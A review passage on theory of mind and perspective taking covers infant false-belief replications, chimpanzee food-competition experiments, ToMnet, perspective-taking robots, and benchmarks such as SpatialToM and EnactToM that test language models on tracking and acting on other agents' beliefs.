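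In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when a person did not reach where she believed a toy was, as if they had expected her to act on her belief. In 2007 Victoria Southgate and her colleagues reported that two-year-olds looked at the place where a person with a false belief was about to reach. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) reviewed similar research on infants' reasoning about knowledge, ignorance and false beliefs. If infants track false beliefs, the older children's failures must come largely from the demands of the test.

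FORRT's *Action Anticipation Through Attribution of False Belief by 2-Year*, a record of attempts to repeat the 2007 study, lists three, all of which failed. In one, only about half of the infants looked to the right place even when they did not need to consider what the person believed. Many of them weren't predicting the person's actions at all, so that attempt provides little evidence about whether infants understand false beliefs.

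Kaltefleiter, Schuwerk and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence for goal- and mixed evidence for false belief-based action prediction*, followed 185 children and tested them at ages two, three and four. They used the original materials from another looking study, which had found signs of false-belief tracking in three- and four-year-olds, but did not find the same effect at any of the three ages.

Doerrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) compared four measures in 66 two-year-olds. Earlier findings did not replicate on two of them, where the children looked in advance and how they communicated with an adult. The other two, looking time and pupil size, changed when an action contradicted a person's belief, but the effect depended on the order in which the children saw the outcomes.

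Findings about young children's sensitivity to ignorance have replicated somewhat better. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2018) fully replicated the finding that two-year-olds are sensitive to what another person doesn't know. A similar task with 18-month-olds gave results like the original, though the researchers ran only one of the two conditions needed to interpret it. When they tested false beliefs at 18 months, looking times suggested that the infants had no clear expectation of what the person would do.

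ManyBabies 2, a collaboration between many infant laboratories, began with knowledge and ignorance and left false beliefs for later. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports the collaboration's results from 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months. Participants watched an animated game of hide-and-seek in which one character chased another. The chaser either knew or did not know where the other was hiding, and the researchers measured which exit participants looked at before the chaser appeared.

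Adults looked towards the exit near the hiding character when the chaser knew where it was, and showed no preference when the chaser was ignorant. The toddlers looked towards that exit in both cases. According to Zimmer, a member of the collaboration, they did so more when the chaser was ignorant. A tendency to look towards the hiding character would explain the toddlers' preference in both conditions, but not why it was stronger in one. Zimmer suggests that the animations differed in timing or were too demanding for the toddlers, and thinks a problem with the materials is plausible because other studies have found that children this age are sensitive to ignorance.

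*What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a decade of ManyBabies projects that larger samples alone can't fix the limitations of the methods. The evidence from infants, especially for false beliefs, is therefore much weaker than the evidence from older children who answer the belief question.

### Apes watching a film

Christopher Krupenye and his colleagues adapted the looking method for chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans in 2016. The apes watched films in which a person in an ape costume hid in one of two haystacks while an actor looked on. After the actor went away, the costumed figure moved to the other haystack and then left the scene. When the actor came back to search, more of the apes looked first at the haystack where he wrongly believed the figure to be than at the other one.

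The figure had left the scene, so an ape that looked for it at its real location would not have picked either haystack, which makes the result hard to explain as an egocentric response. An ape might still expect people to search where they last saw something, without representing their beliefs. A 2019 follow-up tried to rule out simpler rules of this kind by first letting apes learn from their own experience whether a new barrier was see-through. The study also used a measure that has proved unreliable with infants.

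### Why it may be better to track knowledge

A complete record of someone's beliefs takes a lot of memory. Suppose a room has ten objects, each in one of eight places. Ana's record of what Ben believes has nine possible entries for each object, the eight places plus "unknown", which makes about 3.5 billion combinations. She would need less memory if she kept only her own map and marked, for each object, whether Ben also knows where it is. Those ten yes-or-no marks have 1,024 combinations.

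In *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources*, Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2025) argue that agents can often get by with the method that uses fewer cognitive resources. They call it "factive" because it covers only what the observer takes to be true. If Ben knows where the key is, Ana predicts that he will go there. If he doesn't know, she makes no particular prediction. The method gives the same predictions as a complete record except when Ben's belief is false or is right by luck. It would not predict that Ben will return to the empty drawer, and it would fail the Sally-Anne test.

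To find out which strategies make good use of limited resources, Quillien and Taylor-Davies use the information bottleneck, a method for deciding what to keep when storage is costly. In its usual form, it minimizes:

I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y)

Here X is the full situation, Z is what the observer keeps of it, and Y is the other agent's behaviour, which the observer wants to predict. I(X; Z) measures how much information about the situation the observer stores, and I(Z; Y) measures how much that information helps predict the behaviour. β sets the weight of good prediction relative to storage. When β is low, it makes sense to drop details that rarely improve a prediction. If Ben is usually either right or ignorant, his exact false beliefs are such details.

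They conclude that tracking knowledge can be the best use of limited resources. This would explain why, in studies, primates and young children tend to be better at distinguishing knowledge from ignorance than at predicting what someone with a false belief will do. The replications by Powell and colleagues fit this pattern, but the ape films do not, because an observer that tracked only knowledge would have had no reason to prefer either haystack. The ManyBabies results don't fit it well either, since the toddlers failed to distinguish knowledge from ignorance.

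*Knowledge before belief* (2020) also argues that representing knowledge is more basic than representing belief, but for a different reason, which is that representing knowledge helps people learn about the world from others. To learn from Ben, Ana must be able to represent that he knows something she doesn't, such as where he put her glasses. She can't do this with marks on her own map, because the map doesn't show where the glasses are. She needs at least one other kind of entry, for questions that Ben can answer and she can't.

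### Learning the rule by watching

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, tested whether a neural network could learn to predict agents with false beliefs without being given an updating rule. Their network, ToMnet, watches other artificial agents move around a grid and predicts what they will do. It has three parts:

1. The character net turns an agent's behaviour in earlier episodes into a set of numbers that describes the agent, such as which object it prefers.
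2. The mental state net combines this description with what the agent has done so far in the current episode.
3. The prediction net takes both results and the current state of the grid, and predicts the agent's next action and where it will go later.

The watched agents had learned their task by reinforcement learning. Each had to reach a star and then a preferred object, but could see only a five-by-five window of squares around itself. When it reached the star, there was a 10% chance that the other objects would swap places. If this happened outside its window, the agent kept acting as if nothing had moved. The researchers trained ToMnet on 40 such agents and tested it on another 40.

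"Machine Theory of Mind" describes a version of the Sally-Anne test in which an agent passes a blue object that it wants on its way to a star. The objects are then swapped, and the distance between the star and the blue object's old place varies between trials. When the old place was within two squares of the star, the agent saw the swap and became much less likely to turn back. When it was further away, the agent did not see the swap and behaved as before. ToMnet predicted this pattern even though it could see every swap, and it did so even when its training had included no swaps.

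ToMnet did not learn a sharp boundary between what an agent could and could not see. It predicted that distant swaps would affect the agents somewhat more than they did. When the researchers trained it on agents with fields of view of different sizes, it used each agent's past behaviour to estimate how far that agent could see.

These results show that a network can learn to separate its own information from another agent's well enough to predict what that agent will do. But distance alone determined what these agents could see, so the test can't show whether ToMnet tracked what the agent saw or only how far away the swap was. It may have learned simply that distant changes have little effect on an agent's next move. This would also explain the soft boundary and the success without training on swaps.

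Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained a version of ToMnet to predict where other agents believed objects were. The agents learned to report these beliefs, and ToMnet learned to predict the reports from the agents' behaviour. It correctly predicted that agents with small fields of view would more often report outdated locations. The training required direct access to the agents' reported beliefs, which an observer of people would rarely have.

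ToMnet always saw the whole grid, so it never had to work out what another agent knew that ToMnet did not. It also only watched other agents and made no decisions itself. Mao and colleagues cite Julian Jara-Ettinger's calculation that ToMnet needed 32 million examples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old infant, who would have to see 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day to reach that number.

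### Who saw it, and what they believe

Researchers can give language models the Sally-Anne story as text. Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, suspected that models failed questions about such stories because they had to work out what a character knows and answer the question at the same time. Their method, SimToM, uses two prompts. The first has the model list the events in the story that the character knows about. The second gives the model only those events, along with the question.

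In one example, a woman fills a cup with whole milk, and a man swaps it for oat milk without her seeing. She then adds cinnamon, and the customer gets the drink. The model is asked what kind of latte the woman believes the customer received. A model that works from the whole story may answer oat milk with cinnamon. If the first prompt has removed the swap, the story contains only whole milk and cinnamon.

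On false-belief questions from ToMi, a large set of stories like the Sally-Anne test, this method raised GPT-4's score from 25.5% to 87.75%, compared with 74.25% when GPT-4 was asked to reason step by step. GPT-3.5 improved from 67.25% to 81%, but Llama 2 13B dropped from 39.25% to 35.5%. In a test on GPT-3.5, putting both steps into a single prompt worked much less well. When people sorted the events correctly in advance, the models nearly solved the tests.

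Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions to Beliefs*, tested the two steps separately. They labelled every sentence in the ToMi stories with the characters who perceived it, and did the same for FANToM, a set of conversations in which people leave and come back. First they asked eight models who perceived each sentence. On average, the models were right for 78% of the sentences in ToMi and 93% in FANToM. Most did about equally well whether or not the story contained a false belief.

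The researchers then gave the models the correct list of who perceived what and asked about the characters' beliefs. In a third test, a program used the list to delete everything the character had not perceived, and the model received only what was left. The table shows scores for five of the models on ToMi's false-belief questions.

| Model | Whole story | Whole story and correct list | Only what the character perceived |
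|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 72% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 86% | 99% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 28% | 38% | 99% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80% | 32% | 98% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60% | 61% | 97% |

The list contained everything the models needed to apply the updating rule, but only Claude 3 Sonnet improved much with it. Nearly all the errors disappeared when the program deleted the events the character had missed. Jung and colleagues conclude that the models had trouble ignoring irrelevant information, which resembles children's difficulty setting aside what they know.

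Llama's drop from 80% to 32% suggests that its first score did not come from tracking beliefs. When every character had seen the object move, it was right 45% of the time without the list and 81% with it. It seems to have mostly answered with the object's original place without the list and its current place with it. Either habit scores well on one kind of story and poorly on the other, so a false-belief score is weak evidence of belief tracking without a matching score for true beliefs.

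The high scores in the last column also don't show that the models understood belief. The program applies the updating rule for the model by removing the events the character missed, so the model only has to say where the story last puts the object. Even then, GPT-4o was right on only 66% of the true-belief questions, where the character's information already matched the facts. Exposure to so many false-belief stories may have biased it toward answering as if the character were mistaken.

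The conversations in FANToM were much harder. A model got credit only if it correctly answered five types of question about the same piece of information. GPT-4o's score on false beliefs rose from 0.6% with the list to 57% when it saw only what the character had heard. None of the other four models scored above 34%, so deleting the parts the character missed did not fully solve the problem.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do much better on such stories. But the 2026 Director Task still showed a similar gap between working out what someone sees and using that information. SpatialToM, the household test by Yin and colleagues, also tests newer models on what a partner believes.

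The first step is easy with stories, because the text usually specifies who is in the room. It is harder with video. In Zhou and Kong's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro often misjudged which way the other agent was facing.

### Knowledge in three-dimensional scenes

Chen, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *POPKI*, built a program that applies the updating rule to three-dimensional scenes. It watches an animated agent walk to one of two objects, works out which objects the agent could see past the barriers, and infers which one it prefers. For each object *g* and moment *t*, it uses two variables:

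- oᵗ(g) is 1 if the agent can see the object at that moment, and 0 if it can't.
- kᵗ(g) is 1 if the agent knows that the object exists, and 0 if it doesn't.

Seeing an object sets k to 1. If a barrier later hides the object, o goes back to 0, but k can stay at 1 because the agent remembers the object.

The program can't observe the agent's preferences directly, so it compares possible explanations of the agent's path. Slightly simplified, the formula is:

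P(R, C | s) ∝ Σ P(s | k, R, C) P(k | o) P(o | s) P(R) P(C)

In this formula, s is what happened in the scene, including the agent's path, R is how much the agent values each object, and C is how costly it finds moving. The sum is over the different things the agent may have seen and known. An agent that walks past one object to reach another probably prefers the second. But if it never saw the first object, its choice isn't evidence of which it prefers.

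The researchers tested this with 84 adults and 252 trials. In each trial, the agent repeatedly approached one object and then, with both in full view, chose either the same object or the other one. The participants rated how surprising the choice was. When the agent had seen both objects from the start, switching surprised participants much more than choosing the same object again. The difference was much smaller when the agent had seen only one object. When it had seen both before a barrier hid one of them, the difference was large again, though about 20% smaller than when nothing had been hidden.

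POPKI's surprise scores correlated strongly with the participants' ratings (0.85). ToMnet-G, a version of ToMnet that also received information about what the agent could see, had a correlation of 0.38, which was not statistically significant. The correlation was 0.19 for GPT-4o and −0.04 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chen and colleagues attribute the multimodal models' weak correlations to their lack of an explicit record of what the agent has seen. That may be part of the reason, but the comparison favours POPKI because it works with the geometry of the scene, while the multimodal models had to infer the layout from selected frames of the video.

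POPKI's k is a yes-or-no mark for each object, much like the marks in the knowledge-tracking strategy. That was enough for these trials, because the agent was sometimes ignorant of an object but never wrong about where one was. POPKI also assigned about the same surprise to a switch whether the agent had seen both objects throughout or had lost sight of one. Participants gave lower ratings in the second case, perhaps because they allowed for forgetting, which POPKI does not yet model.

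## Acting on another agent's point of view

Ana moved the car key from a drawer to a tin while Ben was out, so she knows he still believes it is in the drawer. If a psychologist asks her where he will look, the question prompts her to think about his beliefs. But when Ben says at home that he is going for a drive, Ana has to notice for herself that he is about to look in the wrong place. She then has to choose an action that fits what he knows, such as telling him about the tin. If there are three tins in the kitchen, she also has to say which one.

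*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls answering questions about another agent's mental state "literal theory of mind" and acting on that mental state "functional theory of mind". An agent can answer such questions well and still act badly. In the Director Task, most of the models could list what the director saw but still chose a block he couldn't see.

### Robots with built-in perspective modules

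Engineers who built early robots of this kind had them routinely check the other person's view, so the robots did not have to detect when a check was needed.

A group at the US Naval Research Laboratory began by studying how astronauts talk while they work. In a NASA training tank, a person watching by video told an astronaut to look for a handrail "by your right hand, almost straight nadir". "By your right hand" gives a position relative to the astronaut's body, while "nadir" means towards the earth. In *Collaborating with Humanoid Robots in Space*, Sofge, Bugajska and colleagues conclude that a robot assistant must be able to mix perspectives within a single instruction, as people do.

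Their test case is much like Ana and Ben's shelves. A robot and a person face each other in a room with two cones, and something hides one cone from the person. She says, "Robot, go to the cone." The robot sees two cones, so the request is ambiguous for the robot but not for her. The group solved this in two ways:

- Polyscheme, a reasoning program, simulates situations that the robot can't currently see. Whenever a person acts, it simulates the world at that moment from the person's position. That simulated world contains only one cone, so the robot goes to it.
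- ACT-R/S, a model of human spatial reasoning, stores a record for each cone with its colour, its location and whether the speaker can see it. A rule lets the robot take a cone only if the speaker can see it. The group ran this version only in simulation.

*Enabling effective human-robot interaction using perspective-taking in robots* (Trafton, Cassimatis and colleagues, 2005) reports that a working robot running Polyscheme solved a series of perspective-taking problems. This shows that the method can run on a real machine, but gives little idea of how often the robot would misunderstand people in an ordinary room.

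A demonstration can be as ambiguous as a request. Breazeal, Berlin and colleagues (2006), in *Using perspective taking to learn from ambiguous demonstrations*, worked on this with a humanoid robot called Leonardo. It keeps two sets of beliefs, its own and its estimate of the human's. The same software maintains both, but the human's set receives a filtered input:

O′ = {P(o) | o ∈ O, V(o) = 1}

O is the set of all observations from the robot's sensors. V(o) is 1 if the human can see the observation o and 0 if not, and P converts positions from the robot's frame to the human's. If the human sees a lit button, and the button then goes behind a barrier and turns off out of the human's sight, the robot, Leonardo, records that the button is off and that the human believes it is on.

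The researchers demonstrated the system with a red button, a green button and two blue ones. Barriers hid both blue buttons from the human, who wanted to teach Leonardo to turn all the buttons on.

1. The human pressed the green button. Leonardo's best guess was that the task was to turn on that button.
2. Leonardo pressed the green button and looked at the human for feedback. The human said "Not quite" and gave another demonstration.
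3. From the human's side, the demonstrations now fitted the rule "turn on any button". Leonardo could see that the blue buttons were still off, so from its own side they fitted only "turn on the buttons we can both see".
4. Leonardo pointed to one of the blue buttons with a questioning expression. The human took down the barrier and confirmed that the blue buttons were part of the task.

When the two views disagreed, Leonardo asked the human instead of guessing which rule they meant. Its program repeats the question every 45 seconds until the human says yes or no. This design is sensible because a teacher who can't see a button might or might not want it on. This paper's evidence for the design is a single worked demonstration. A related paper, *Perspective Taking: An Organizing Principle for Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, compares a robot architecture built on the same idea with human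 learners on a set of tasks.

*A framework for endowing an interactive robot with reasoning capabilities* (Milliez, Warnier and colleagues, 2014) describes a robot that passes the Sally-Anne test. Its software, SPARK, uses the geometry of the room to work out what each person can see, and it keeps track of what each believes. SPARK changes its record of where a person thinks an object is only when she sees that it has moved or the robot tells her so, according to *Users' Belief Awareness in Reinforcement Learning-based Situated Human-Robot Dialogue Management* (Ferreira, Milliez and colleagues, 2015).

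Ferreira and colleagues used these records in conversation. In one example, a woman sees a red book on the bedside table. While she is away, somebody swaps it with a brown book from the kitchen table. If she then asks for the book on the bedside table, a robot using only its own map would bring her the brown one. Their system looks up her description in its own map and in the one it keeps for her, finds a different book in each, and can tell her about the change before fetching anything.

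The system uses reinforcement learning to learn when to correct a false belief. It loses one point for every turn of the conversation and gains 20 for carrying out the right command, so a correction is worthwhile when it prevents a wrong delivery or several rounds of questions. Ferreira and colleagues compared versions with and without the belief records in user trials in a simulated flat, and they present the comparison as support for the approach.

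### Giving instructions to someone with a different view

An agent that gives instructions has to choose words its listener can understand from the listener's position. People often fail to do this. Li, Scalise and colleagues (2016) collected instructions for picking out a block on a table. They found that 58% of the instructions depended on someone's perspective, as "the block on the left" does, and it was unclear whose in more than half of those, so the listener had to guess. When instructions depended on perspective, people took longer to process them and were less accurate at finding the intended block.

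Li and colleagues recommend avoiding instructions that depend on the viewer's position, such as "the block on the left", where possible. "The block next to the cup" means the same thing to everyone, so the speaker doesn't have to work out how the table looks to the listener. She still has to notice that the listener's left may differ from her own. When a robot can't avoid words such as "left", it can use the listener's left instead of its own. In the user study in *The impact of adding perspective-taking to spatial referencing during human–robot interaction*, people found objects faster when the robot described positions from their perspective.

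### A simulated home with 14 kinds of question

Yin and colleagues tested whether current multimodal models can go from seeing a scene to acting on a partner's view of it. Their test, SpatialToM, takes place in a simulated home called VirtualHome. One agent, the observer, explores the rooms and watches a partner do the same. The model receives the observer's pictures or video and answers questions about the partner. The 1,172 questions are divided into three tiers, with 502 on perception, 530 on cognition and 140 on action.

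A program computes the answers from the simulator's records of where everything was, where each agent was looking and what each did. In questions about knowledge, a clear glimpse of an object counts as seeing it. An object counts as remembered but out of sight if the partner has seen it before and can't see it now.

The questions on belief revision need more careful rules. The partner first sees two similar bottles in different places, and the observer then moves one of them. The correct answer depends on what the partner saw of the move:

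- If it saw the observer take the bottle and could link that bottle to its new place, it believes the bottle is there.
- If it saw the observer take the bottle but not where it went, it knows only that the bottle has moved.
- If it missed the removal but saw a similar bottle arrive somewhere, it can't tell which bottle moved, so its belief is uncertain.
- If it saw nothing, it believes the bottle is where it was.

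The collaboration questions turn a prediction into a choice. There are four bottles, and the partner has seen two of them. Both agents have to choose a bottle at the same moment without talking. The question states that the partner takes the nearest bottle it has seen, and that the observer should take the unseen bottle furthest from the partner's choice:

- partner's choice: p = the bottle in K nearest to the partner
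- observer's choice: the bottle outside K furthest from p

In one example, the partner has seen a bottle on the stove, 2.64 metres away, and one by the sink, 3.96 metres away, so it will take the one on the stove. The bottles the partner has not seen are on the kitchen table, 3.38 metres from the stove, and on the dishwasher, 2.02 metres from the stove. The observer should take the one on the kitchen table.

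The table shows how three models did when they answered directly. The tier averages give each kind of question equal weight.

| What the model has to work out | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Perception (average)** | **74%** | **67%** | **50%** |
| Which picture shows the partner's view | 65% | 53% | 42% |
| Which picture has the partner's left and right correct | 84% | 77% | 56% |
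| Which object the partner can see | 82% | 75% | 53% |
| Whether something hides an object from the partner | 71% | 65% | 48% |
| Which object the partner never sees as it moves | 63% | 57% | 43% |
| When the partner had a given view | 81% | 77% | 60% |
| **Cognition (average)** | **58%** | **56%** | **42%** |
| What the partner has seen and remembers | 42% | 61% | 36% |
| What the partner's search reveals about its beliefs | 88% | 96% | 82% |
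| What the partner believes after an object moves | 43% | 23% | 20% |
| Which objects both agents have come across | 63% | 50% | 31% |
| Which object the partner is asking for | 54% | 52% | 44% |
| **Action (average)** | **58%** | **59%** | **49%** |
| How to direct the partner, or where it will turn | 67% | 65% | 52% |
| What the partner believes the observer knows | 38% | 41% | 28% |
| Which object to choose, given the partner's choice | 69% | 71% | 67% |

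Across all 14 kinds of question, Gemini 4 Argon averaged 65%, GPT-6 Astra 62%, Claude Opus 5.5 47% and Qwen3.8-27B 37%. All four models did best on perception, but this doesn't prove that the other tiers involve harder reasoning, because the question formats differ. The perception questions have four options each, while two kinds of cognition question have eight, and others require the model to name an exact set.

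Scores varied more within the cognition tier than between tiers. GPT-6 Astra was almost always right about what a partner had learned from a search. For example, if a partner that collects every beer it finds opens a refrigerator and leaves without taking a beer, the partner must believe there was none inside. But Astra scored only 23% on belief revision, barely better than guessing among the five options.

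Yin and colleagues also had the models keep a written summary of what each agent had seen and update it during the video. This raised Gemini's overall score to 72% and its belief-revision score from 43% to 71%. Astra's overall score fell slightly, to 60%. The summaries required extra calls to the model, so Gemini's improvement might come partly from the additional processing.

People averaged about 94% on a sample of 70 questions, five of each kind. On the same questions, Gemini scored 71% and Astra 61% when answering directly. The human score comes from a pilot study whose only participants were authors of the paper. They knew the test's rules well, so other people might score lower.

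### Is perception the bottleneck?

A model may give a wrong answer because it misreads the video or because it reasons badly about what it sees. To separate these causes, Yin and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra complete written records in place of the videos. The records listed where everything was at the start, where each agent's camera pointed over time and what each agent did. For questions with still pictures, the model received both the pictures and the records. The records did not specify what either agent saw or believed, so the model still had to infer this.

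On 280 questions, 20 of each kind, Astra's accuracy rose from 61.1% to 87.1%. The average for the action tier rose from 58% to 97%, with perfect scores on guidance and collaboration. When the model had the facts of the scene and a question that specified what to work out, it could nearly always use the partner's perspective to choose an action.

Perception therefore seems to be the main obstacle for most of these questions. The comparison doesn't isolate perception, though, because the records replaced video with text, which may be easier for the model to reason about, and included facts that the observer could not have seen. More frequent video frames didn't help much. Astra scored 60% on what the partner had seen whether it received one frame every two seconds or the full reference input, so its difficulty there probably didn't come from having too few frames.

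Belief revision improved only from 25% to 45%. In 14 of the 20 questions, the correct answer was that the partner was uncertain, but Astra said so in only five. In the other nine, it named a definite place even though the partner couldn't have known which object had moved.

Astra made the opposite mistake when it had to work out which of two objects the partner was asking for. In these questions, the partner explores partly out of sight, and the observer can sometimes rule out one object because the partner had no time to reach it. Astra answered "unsure" to all 20 questions, both with the video and with the complete records. Ten of them had enough evidence for a definite answer, so its score stayed at 50%. These two kinds of question account for 21 of the 36 remaining errors. Better vision would not fix them, because the model had the physical facts and still misjudged what followed from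 them.

With the videos, Astra also confused what it knew with what the partner thought it knew. In five questions, the observer watched the partner inspect cabinets without the partner seeing. Astra answered as if the partner knew what the observer had learned. It made this mistake at every reduced frame rate, but not when given the complete records.

This kind of judgement matters when two people meet in a corridor and each has to guess where the other thinks they are going. In Zhou and Kong's simpler test, a model has to say where another agent thinks the observer is. Gemini scored 34% when it answered directly from the observer's video. Splitting the work between two models raised the score to 51%.

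### Predicting a partner's choice and ignoring it

The collaboration questions in SpatialToM include an instruction to predict the partner's choice before choosing for the observer. Yin and colleagues also built a scenario to test whether GPT-6 Astra would do this without that instruction. The observer sees two objects go into separate cabinets, while the partner sees only one of them. Each agent must collect one object at the same time, without communicating. The instructions state that the partner will go to the object it saw, so the observer should go to the other cabinet.

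The researchers made two videos of this scenario, with the partner seeing a different object in each. When they asked separate questions, Astra correctly located the objects and predicted that the partner would go to a different cabinet in each video. When they asked for a plan, it sent the observer to the same cabinet both times. In one video, the partner was also heading to this cabinet, so both agents would have gone for the same object and left the other behind.

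The result suggests that the model did not use its own prediction. It is weak evidence of how often this happens, because it comes from a single constructed scenario with two videos, and the researchers didn't run the plans in the simulator. The model might also have been biased toward one cabinet for an unrelated reason.

### Working together with few messages

EnactToM, by Juneja and colleagues, is a larger test of acting on another agent's point of view. It has 300 tasks in a simulated home, most for three agents. Each agent has private information, can enter only some of the rooms and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent might know which cabinet an object belongs in, but only another can reach that cabinet. The agents have to work out whom to tell, what to say and when.

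Juneja and colleagues use an operator, K, to describe what agents need to know. If φ is the fact that a bowl is on the table, K_B(φ) means that agent B knows this, and K_A(K_B(φ)) means that A knows that B knows it. A task counts as solved if everything in the home ends up in the required state. The researchers turn the K statements into separate questions at the end, such as what state another agent thinks the fridge is in. Before accepting a task, they check that agents can complete it when they all have the private information.

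Seven models each attempted every task three times. The tasks were split into a standard set and a hard set, and no model solved any hard task in all three runs. On average, the models answered the belief questions on the hard tasks correctly 45% of the time. These figures exaggerate the gap between solving the tasks and answering the belief questions, because solving a task three times in a row is harder than answering correctly in a single run. The table uses single-run averages for both.

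| Model | Standard: tasks solved | Standard: belief questions | Hard: tasks solved | Hard: belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |

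The gap on the hard tasks is still large, about 5% versus 45%. On the standard tasks, only o3 and GPT-5.4-mini did clearly better on the questions than on the tasks themselves, and both Gemini models did worse on the questions. A model can evidently complete some of these tasks without being able to report what its partners know. The last three models in the table had some missing runs, which count as failures.

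Models scored lower on the hard set than on the standard set partly because of how the tasks were made. An AI agent wrote new tasks after seeing examples, and tasks that current models had failed made up 90% of the examples for the hard set and 80% for the standard set. Choosing tasks that particular models failed doesn't fully explain the low scores, because the Gemini models' scores also fell sharply and those models weren't used to choose the examples.

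Juneja and colleagues reviewed 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination of what the agents knew. In eight cases, an agent did its part without making sure that a teammate who needed to know found out. One agent opened a fridge and told nobody, although others needed to know it was open. In seven cases, an agent shared a vital fact only after a partner had acted on a wrong guess. Agents also wasted messages by writing to partners they couldn't reach or by asking partners to work in rooms those partners couldn't enter.

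The researchers normally reject a task if an agent's private information includes hints about how to work with the others, since working that out is part of the test. When they relaxed this check, agents solved 43.5% of tasks, up from 26.7%. The researchers attribute the increase to agents following the hints instead of working out what their partners knew.

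## Chimpanzee experiments and the problem of simpler rules

Like the agents in EnactToM that followed hints, an animal can sometimes do the right thing without working out what another sees or knows. A chimpanzee that leaves food alone while a stronger animal is looking at the food may understand that the other animal sees it. Or it may have learned, after losing many meals, to leave food that is in front of a stronger animal's face. In most everyday situations, this behaviour rule would lead to the same choices as perspective taking.

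### Begging from people

In 1996 Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy let chimpanzees beg for food from one of two people, only one of whom could see them. According to *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (Hare, Call and Tomasello, 2001), the chimpanzees begged from the right person when one faced them and the other had her back turned, but chose indiscriminately when one had a bucket over her head. They may have been following a rule such as "beg from whoever's front is towards you", which doesn't identify the right person when both people face the chimpanzee and one is wearing a bucket.

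Chimpanzees also did badly when they had to judge what people knew. In a 1990 study by Povinelli and colleagues, they came to prefer asking a person who had watched someone hide the food over one who hadn't, but only after scores of trials with feedback after each one. The researchers could not repeat the result with another group.

Hare and colleagues suggest that these tests were unnatural for chimpanzees, which almost always compete for food that one animal can keep for itself. A person who offers to help them get such food is outside their normal experience. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) add that nearly all the negative laboratory results came from tasks requiring cooperative communication with people, whereas many of the promising observations in the wild involved competition. Jane Goodall, for instance, reported that one chimpanzee spotted fruit in a tree and avoided even looking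 at it until the others had left.

### Competing for food

This explanation predicts that chimpanzees will do better when they compete with each other. Hare, Call and colleagues tested this in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (2000). They put a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee in rooms on opposite sides of a third room. Both could look under their partly raised doors while a person placed two pieces of food in the middle room. In the main arrangement, one piece lay in the open and a small barrier hid the other from the dominant, but not from the subordinate.

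The dominants took nearly all the food they could see and reach. The subordinates went for the hidden piece much more often than for the visible one. Because the subordinates might have been avoiding the food the dominant was heading for, the researchers gave them a short head start, which forced them to choose before the dominant came in. On some trials the researchers also shut the dominant's door so that the subordinate could not watch the dominant. Another control used a transparent barrier, and the subordinates acted as if they knew it did not block the dominant's view.

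The 2001 experiments tested whether chimpanzees also keep track of what a rival has seen in the past. There were two barriers, and the single piece of food was always on the subordinate's side of one of them. The subordinate watched everything, while the dominant's experience varied:

- Uninformed: the dominant's door was closed while a person hid the food.
- Misinformed: the dominant saw the person hide the food behind one barrier, but its door was closed when the person moved the food to the other.
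- Informed: in a control for each condition, the dominant watched the same events from start to finish.

Nine subordinates took part in 33 pairs, with 16 trials for each pair. In each comparison, eight of the nine got more food when the dominant was uninformed or misinformed than when it was informed, and the other got the same amount in both conditions. Their behaviour didn't change noticeably over the four sessions, so they probably did not learn this during the experiment.

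The subordinates might have held back because seeing the dominant watch the food intimidated them. This would explain the difference between the uninformed condition and its control, but not the misinformed result, because the dominant had watched the hiding in both the misinformed condition and its control. A narrower version of this explanation is that a dominant's stare marks one place as its own. In a control from the 2000 study, only the dominant could see where the food was, and the subordinates chose between the two places at random, so the dominant's behaviour neither drew them to the food nor kept them away.

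In a second experiment, the researchers sometimes replaced the dominant that had watched the food being hidden with one that had not. Seven of the eight subordinates got more food when competing against the newcomer, and the eighth got the same amount in both conditions. The subordinates seemed to remember which dominant had seen the food.

In a third experiment, there were two pieces of food, and the dominant had seen a person hide only one of them. The subordinates showed no clear preference for the other piece. Hare and colleagues attribute this to a new tactic among the dominants. On 34% of trials, the dominant followed the subordinate to whichever barrier it approached. Against a dominant that did this, it hardly mattered which food it knew about. Remembering two pieces may also have been too difficult. These explanations are plausible, but the negative result matters because this was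 the experiment in which the chimpanzees had to choose between food the dominant knew about and food it didn't.

Hare and colleagues interpret the results as Level 1 perspective taking. They suggest the subordinate may use a "rewind strategy", recalling the hiding and acting as if the rival were watching it happen now. They found no sign that chimpanzees imagine how things look from another position.

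### A failed replication

Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, tried to repeat the 2000 result in eight experiments with seven chimpanzees. They distinguished the food a subordinate reached for first from the food it had at the end. Only the first reach shows what the subordinate preferred. If the dominant comes in and takes the visible piece, the subordinate may end up with the hidden piece because nothing else is left.

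In the first full test with a barrier, the subordinates got the hidden piece of food significantly more often than the visible one, as in the 2000 study. Their first reaches showed no such preference. In four of the 19 pairs the subordinate reached first for the hidden food more often, in eight it favoured the visible food, and in seven it favoured neither.

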